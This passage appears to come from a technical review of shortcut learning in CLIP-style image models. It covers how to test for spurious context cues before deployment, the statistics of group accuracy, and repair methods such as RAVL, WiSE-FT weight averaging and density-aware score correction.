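FashionCLIP was trained on pictures of products on white backgrounds, so it may do worse on street photographs. The closest evidence is its mixed results on DEEP, whose pictures include people, and KAGL, whose products are on white backgrounds. The two test sets contain different products and labels, so comparing them does not measure the effect of photographing the same garment on the street instead of in a studio.

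A large drop in accuracy on street photographs could have causes other than a shortcut. A coat on a moving person is folded, partly hidden and unevenly lit, which makes it harder for any model to recognise. To separate these effects from the background's, a researcher could photograph the same garment on a hanger and on a person, each against a white wall and in a street. If accuracy fell mainly when the background changed, the background would be the likely cause. If it fell mainly when someone wore the garment, the model would need more pictures of clothes on people, and a plain backdrop would not help much.

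## Choosing, testing and repairing a model for deployment

Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of pictures with usual contexts and 50% of those with unusual ones. If 95% of the pictures it receives have usual contexts, its average accuracy is

$$
0.95\times 90\%+0.05\times 50\%=88\%
$$

If usual and unusual contexts become equally common, accuracy drops to 70%, even though the model and its prompts have not changed. Accuracy falls by 4 points for each 10-point rise in the share of unusual contexts. If that share doubled from 5% to 10%, average accuracy would fall by only 2 points, which an operator could easily attribute to chance.

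At the original mix, the model mislabels 1,200 of 10,000 pictures, including 250 of the 500 unusual ones. The harm from these errors depends on what the unusual pictures show. In tests for a collapsed lung, they may be X-rays of patients who have no chest drain yet and still need the diagnosis.

Image search can also fail on pictures that contain the cue but not the object. Suppose an archive holds 100 photographs of fire hydrants and 20,000 street scenes without one. If the model wrongly finds a hydrant in 1% of those street scenes, the search returns 200 false results, twice the number of real hydrant photographs. A test that used only pictures of hydrants would miss this problem.

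### Shortcuts in released models

The clearest documented cases come from tests of released models rather than reports of harm to users. In *RAVL*, Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) searched 12 such models for image features whose presence changed accuracy. On a set of scene photographs, OpenAI's ViT-B/16 recognised 79.4% of fast food restaurants with a shop sign in view and 31.2% of those without one. A mapping project that used this model could undercount restaurants in places where signs are rare.

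Each class has 50 test pictures and, judging by the percentages, 34 of the restaurant pictures include a sign and 16 do not. The 48-point gap therefore has a margin of error of about 26 points, and the researchers picked it out because it was large. A sign is also reasonable evidence of a restaurant, so whether relying on signs is a fault depends on how the model will be used.

The same search covered PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on medical images and captions. It recognised an enlarged heart in 35.3% of X-rays that showed metal clips on the patient's clothing and 20.0% of those that did not. This result is less certain because the "enlarged heart" labels came from another AI model, and because an appendix gives an accuracy of 14.0% for all the X-rays with that label, which is impossible if both subgroups scored higher.

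### When an image encoder feeds a language model

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked five multimodal language models whether a given object was in a picture. For each object, GPT-4 proposed cues that often appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector ranked the pictures by how clearly each cue appeared. The researchers compared the models' answers for pictures at the top and bottom of each ranking and kept the cue for which the answers differed most.

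On COCO photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. In photographs without the object, the cue made the model 26 times as likely to report the object. Such a ratio can be large simply because false reports are rare without the cue, and keeping only the largest gap for each object exaggerates the typical effect. The gaps were still larger than those from a random baseline.

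Changing the prompt barely helped, even when the new prompt warned the model about the cue. The models often still reported an object after the researchers had removed the parts of the image representation that covered it. The image encoder showed similar biases when tested without the language model. Adding a language model therefore does not reliably correct a shortcut in the encoder.

All five models showed the problem, including a version of LLaVA, which uses OpenAI's CLIP encoder. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o-mini's encoder, so that model's result can't be attributed to CLIP. None of the five is among the largest current models. To find out how much of a shortcut a multimodal model inherits from its CLIP encoder, a researcher could give both the same pictures.

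### What to test before use

A useful test starts with a list of contexts that could mislead the model. Yang and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet can supply candidates, but someone who knows the subject has to judge which are spurious. For example, a model that fails on taxis that are not yellow may be giving too much weight to a legitimate feature, while a model that fails on boats out of the water is more likely to be using a spurious one.

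For each object and cue, Hosseini and colleagues divide pictures into four groups, which also suit a test before deployment. The hydrant example gives:

| | Road in view | No road |
|---|---|---|
| hydrant | usual context | missed hydrants |
| no hydrant | false reports caused by the road | ordinary false reports |

For a zero-shot classifier, the lower row needs a "none of these" option.

Each group needs enough pictures for a precise estimate of its accuracy. With 125 pictures and an accuracy of 60%, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 370 pictures, and reducing it to 3 points takes about 1,020. If only 5% of the user's pictures have unusual contexts, a random sample would need about 7,400 pictures to include 370 of them. Collecting the unusual ones deliberately takes fewer pictures. The user can then measure each group separately and weight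 the group accuracies by the shares expected in use. Changing the weights lets the user predict accuracy for several possible mixes from the same results.

The baseline for a specialised model is its parent, and testing both on the same pictures reduces the margin of error in the comparison. Suppose that, out of 125 pictures, the specialised model alone classifies 20 correctly and the parent alone classifies 8 correctly. The specialised model's accuracy is then 9.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error of about 8 points. If each model had classified a different set of 125 pictures, the margin would be about 12 points, too wide to establish that the specialised model is more accurate.

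The test should also include other inputs that users are likely to submit. A fashion model may receive street photographs or pictures of dogs, and a pathology model may receive slides with unfamiliar stains. For inputs that fit none of the classes, the test should measure how often the model still gives a confident label.

Accuracy on ordinary validation data is a poor guide to which checkpoint to deploy. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet at two learning rates. The two models' accuracy differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet but by up to 8 points on shifted versions of it. A developer should therefore compare checkpoints on the difficult groups and keep a separate set of images for the final test.

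### Corruptions chosen for a domain

Image quality, as well as context, can change when a model is in use. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepBench, a tool for testing how models handle such changes. A user describes the domain, and GPT-4o chooses suitable corruptions from a fixed list, such as blur, noise, shadow, rain and cloud. The researchers asked GPT-4o ten times for each of six domains and used the corruptions it chose most often. It chose cloud for satellite images and never chose rain for medical ones.

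DeepBench can work without labels by measuring how often a corruption changes the model's answer. If 3 of 10 corrupted versions of a picture get a different label from the original, the flip rate is 0.3. Across corruptions, flip rates mostly rose as accuracy fell. But a model that gives every picture the same label has a flip rate of zero, so the measure cannot replace a labelled test.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks best. In the driving test, CLIP had the lowest error on corrupted images relative to a baseline, but SigLIP and ALIGN, another CLIP-style model, changed their answers less often. In the medical test, SigLIP's relative error was 3.4 times CLIP's. Most of that difference came from SigLIP's lower accuracy on clean images, 59% compared with CLIP's 97%. Corruption added about the same number of errors to both models.

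Koddenbrock and colleagues conclude that CLIP is more robust than SigLIP and ALIGN, but the CLIP encoder they tested was larger than the other two models. They also contradict themselves on image size. They write that higher resolution reduces robustness in every domain, but in their results the 336-pixel version of CLIP had lower relative error than the 224-pixel baseline in all six domains.

Two versions of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with different activation functions (simple formulas applied inside the network) scored 97% and 85% on clean medical images. OpenAI's original weights use the function in the higher-scoring version, so the other may be the same weights run with the wrong setting. A developer can catch such a mistake by checking that the installed model reproduces its published accuracy.

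The study tested no specialised models, and its medical task was to recognise the type of scan, not a disease. Its corruptions also do not test for context shortcuts, since adding rain to a picture of a ship, for example, leaves the water in place. The flip rate could still help test for these shortcuts if a tester replaced the backgrounds instead of corrupting the whole image.

### Region-aware fine-tuning

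RAVL, the method that found the restaurant signs, can also retrain a model to rely less on such cues. It needs a validation set with class labels, but no labels for the contexts.

1. Divide each validation picture into regions, and cluster regions with similar vectors. One cluster may contain flowers and another butterflies.
2. For each cluster, look at misclassified pictures from classes that the model recognises less often when the cluster is present. Count how often the region that best matches the wrong answer belongs to the cluster. Discard the cluster if this share is below a quarter.
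3. Rank the remaining clusters by how much accuracy changes when they are present.
4. Find regions like the top-ranked cluster in the training pictures, and fine-tune the image encoder again. Extra terms in the loss pull the other regions towards the correct class name and push the suspect regions away from the class names.

For the ranking, let $p_{in}$ be the accuracy for a class on the $n_{in}$ pictures that contain the cluster, and $p_{out}$ the accuracy on the $n_{out}$ pictures that do not. The gap is

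$$
G=\frac{2\min(n_{in},n_{out})}{n_{in}+n_{out}}\,(p_{in}-p_{out})
$$

The fraction reduces the influence of rare features. For the restaurant signs it is 32/50, or 0.64, which reduces the gap from 48.2 points to 31. RAVL then adds up the sizes of these gaps over all classes.

Varma and colleagues tested the search on 654 models that they had fine-tuned on deliberately biased data. On average, 61.8% of the ten regions that RAVL ranked highest contained the planted cue. They report this as a 191% improvement over the closest alternative, which was a random ordering that scored 21.2%. The four existing methods did slightly worse than random on average. For the strongest shortcuts, RAVL reached 91.1% and the best existing method reached 42.0%.

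The gains from the repair were smaller. In the 106 cases where the search had worked best, worst-group accuracy was 31.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 40.8% with RAVL. Showing the model more pictures from the rare groups RAVL had identified gave 37.7%. The reported 8.2% gain is the relative increase from 37.7% to 40.8%, which is about 3 percentage points. Average accuracy also rose, from 64.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 70.2% with RAVL.

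RAVL's extra terms added only about 0.15 seconds to each training step on one graphics card. A more serious limitation is that RAVL looks for cues in particular regions of an image. It could find a clip or a flower, but Varma and colleagues say it is not designed for features of the whole image, such as brightness. RAVL would probably miss a hospital's stain colour for the same reason.

Yang and colleagues repair shortcuts partly through language. After an expert identifies a spurious feature, they add loss terms that separate its description from the class name. They train only the final projections into the shared space, which reduces the computation needed. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 23% higher than after ordinary fine-tuning for a ResNet-50 and 32% higher for a Vision Transformer, with the same average accuracy.

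### Averaging the parent and the fine-tuned model

WiSE-FT, the method that Wortsman and colleagues propose, combines a fine-tuned model with its parent. A developer fine-tunes the parent as usual, and then averages each weight with its original value:

$$
\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1
$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the parent's weights, $\theta_1$ is the fine-tuned weights, and $\alpha$ is the share given to the fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when no better value is known. The result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than either original, and trying another $\alpha$ needs no further training.

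The table gives their results for OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images. The last column gives the average result across five shifted test sets, which include sketches, renditions and objects in unusual settings.

| Model | ImageNet | Shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| parent | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| fine-tuned on ImageNet | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| average of the two, $\alpha=0.5$ | 86.8% | 76.9% |

Averaging needs no context labels, and it also raised performance over plain fine-tuning by 3.5 points on satellite images and 6.2 points on wildlife-camera pictures under similar shifts. But these tests measure accuracy on different kinds of image, not on groups defined by label and context, so they do not show that averaging weakens a background shortcut.

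If fine-tuning changes only a final linear layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, so the effect on a shortcut is easy to calculate. Suppose fine-tuning taught the model to rely on background colour. Each invented number is a margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the highest score of any wrong class.

| Share of fine-tuned model | Usual colour | Misleading colour |
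|---|---|---|
| $\alpha=0$ (parent) | +2 | +2 |
| $\alpha=0.2$ | +3.2 | +0.4 |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | +5 | −2 |
| $\alpha=1$ (fine-tuned) | +8 | −6 |

With the fine-tuned model's share of the average at 0.5, the averaged model still gives the wrong answer when the colour is misleading. A smaller share corrects the error but loses more of the gain from fine-tuning. If the parent model already relies on the colour cue, averaging can't be expected to remove that reliance.

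Averaging all the layers of two unrelated networks usually produces a useless model. Averaging works here because the fine-tuned weights start from the parent's and stay fairly close to them. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) describes an exception in which a middle value of $\alpha$ was not close to the best, possibly because a different form of fine-tuning had moved the weights too far.

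Users of PLIP, the first FashionCLIP and RemoteCLIP could try the method, but CONCH has no CLIP parent to average with. The benefit may also be small if the parent performs no better than chance in the domain. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023), unmodified CLIP scored between 50% and 52% on the Camelyon pathology images, which is about chance for two classes.

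A developer can also try to prevent new shortcuts during fine-tuning. In *StarFT*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) found that contrastive fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered CLIP's accuracy on Waterbirds pictures where the bird and background conflict. Their method adds background phrases such as "in the mountains" to the training captions, and penalises the model if its response to these captions moves away from the parent model's. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 14.3% and average accuracy by 3.0%, without training on that dataset. Because the method uses the parent's responses as its target, it too is better suited to preventing new shortcuts than removing inherited ones.

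### Correcting scores without training

Density-Aware Translation (DAT) changes how a model scores each picture without changing its weights (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*).

1. Collect a small set of reference pictures for every combination of class $y$ and context $a$, such as water birds on land.
2. Calculate the similarity $s_{y,a}$ between the new picture and a prompt that names both the class and the context.
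3. Calculate how far the picture lies from its nearest reference pictures in that group, relative to the typical spacing within the group. This ratio, $D_{y,a}$, is near 1 for a typical member and larger for an outlier.
4. Divide the similarity by a power of the ratio:

$$
\tilde{s}_{y,a}=\frac{s_{y,a}}{D_{y,a}^{\lambda}}
$$

5. Choose the class with the highest corrected score. The comparison also includes an average score for each class over its contexts.

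Suppose an image of a water bird on land has a similarity of 0.26 to "land bird on land" and 0.24 to "water bird on land", so the original model misclassifies it as a land bird. If the ratios are 1.1 and 1.0, and $\lambda$ is 10, the corrected scores are 0.10 and 0.24, and the image is correctly classified as a water bird.

With $\lambda$ at 10, a difference of less than 1% between the ratios would have been enough to reverse the order. The corrected model works much like a classifier that compares pictures with labelled examples, so it is zero-shot only in a loose sense. On Waterbirds, the method used 56 reference pictures per group, or 224 in all, including every picture of a water bird on land in the training set. The main comparison does not include a simple classifier trained on the same 224 pictures, which would be a fairer test of what the density formula adds.

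A variant called DAT* uses CLIP itself to infer each reference picture's context, so it needs class labels but no context labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy. BiomedCLIP is specialised for biomedical images.

| Test | Model | Unmodified | DAT | DAT* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 83.3% | 79.8% |
| Waterbirds | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 75.1% | 64.0% |
| CelebA | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 78.9% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
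| COVID-19 X-rays | BiomedCLIP | 44.8% | 65.2% | 72.4% |
| satellite images | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 18.1% | 27.8% | 18.6% |

The gains on Waterbirds were large, and average accuracy also rose. DAT* did well on Waterbirds with the ViT-L/14, even though its $\lambda$ of 1 gives the prompts more influence. It barely helped on satellite images, perhaps because CLIP could not reliably infer the context.

Based on the X-ray results, the correction may work on a specialised model, but the reported percentages are consistent with groups of only 23 to 29 pictures. A score of 65.2% on 23 pictures has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the apparent advantage of DAT* over DAT could easily be due to chance.

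The main drawback is reduced flexibility, since every new class needs reference pictures as well as a text prompt. Naming the contexts in the prompts was an unreliable substitute. On Waterbirds, it raised the worst-group accuracy of CLIP's ResNet-50 from 35.4% to 49.8% but lowered that of the ViT-L/14 from 31.9% to 10.4%.

Other corrections edit the image vectors. Zhao splits each vector into 50 components and removes those that match descriptions of the background. *PRISM* (2025) assumes that text contains biases similar to those in images, and uses the biases it finds in text to correct the image vectors.

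The next table compares what the main repairs need and where researchers have tried them.

| Repair | Labels needed | Further training | Tests on specialised models |
|---|---|---|---|
| region-aware fine-tuning (RAVL) | classes, on a validation set | yes | PubMedCLIP, for the search only |
| language-based loss terms | classes, plus an expert's judgement of each cue | yes, final projections only | none |
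| weight averaging (WiSE-FT) | none beyond those for fine-tuning | no | CLIP fine-tuned on satellite and wildlife images |
| density correction (DAT) | classes and contexts, on a reference set | no | BiomedCLIP |
| density correction (DAT*) | classes, on a reference set | no | BiomedCLIP |

### Whether another shortcut takes over

A model that stops using the background may rely more on something else. Li and colleagues, who introduced UrbanCars, found that methods designed to suppress one shortcut could strengthen another, which they called a "Whac-A-Mole dilemma". For example, if using the road no longer lowers the model's loss during retraining, the model may use the cow beside the car instead.

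A correction applied after training cannot teach the model a new association, but it can make the answer depend more on the associations that remain. Suppose that when a model classifies a car, the car itself contributes 2 to the margin, the background 3 and an accompanying object 1. Removing the background's contribution raises the object's share from a sixth to a third. The main experiments on RAVL and DAT would not reveal this increase, because each biased dataset for RAVL has one planted cue and the Waterbirds groups used for DAT vary only the background. WiSE-FT's tests do not separate cues at all. Anyone who repairs a model should therefore repeat the whole test, including for cues that the repair did not target.

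### A specialised model, a general one, or both

A specialised model is the defensible choice when nearly all inputs come from its domain and it is more accurate than the model it was adapted from in every group that matters, not just on average. If even the best model is too inaccurate in an important group, the operator can send that group's cases to a person, provided they can be recognised in advance.

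A general-purpose model makes more sense when inputs are varied or the list of classes changes often, since specialised models can become worse at recognising everyday categories. Yang and colleagues add practical reasons, such as easier maintenance and a lack of labelled data for training a specialised model. Robustness varies so much between general-purpose checkpoints that each candidate needs its own test.

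Routing sends each input to whichever model suits it. The following accuracies are invented.

| | Inputs from the domain (80%) | Other inputs (20%) | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| specialised model | 85% | 20% | 72% |
| general-purpose model | 60% | 75% | 63% |
| perfect routing | 85% | 75% | 83% |
| routing that is right 90% of the time | 82.5% | 69.5% | 79.9% |

If the router makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of input, it has to be right about 65% of the time for the combined system to beat the specialised model alone. The combined system also requires maintaining a second model and the router.

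The router can also learn a shortcut. A router trained to separate catalogue pictures from web photographs may rely on the white backdrop, and would then send a coat photographed in the street to the general-purpose model. Its test set therefore needs domain objects in unusual settings and everyday objects on white backdrops.

A simpler form of routing uses whichever model is more confident. Results from Wortsman and colleagues give this some support, since the parent had larger margins on shifted images and a fine-tuned classifier had larger margins on ImageNet. But a shortcut can also produce a confident wrong answer, and margins from separately trained models may be on different scales. When the two models share a parent and an architecture, weight averaging is an easier option to test before building a router.
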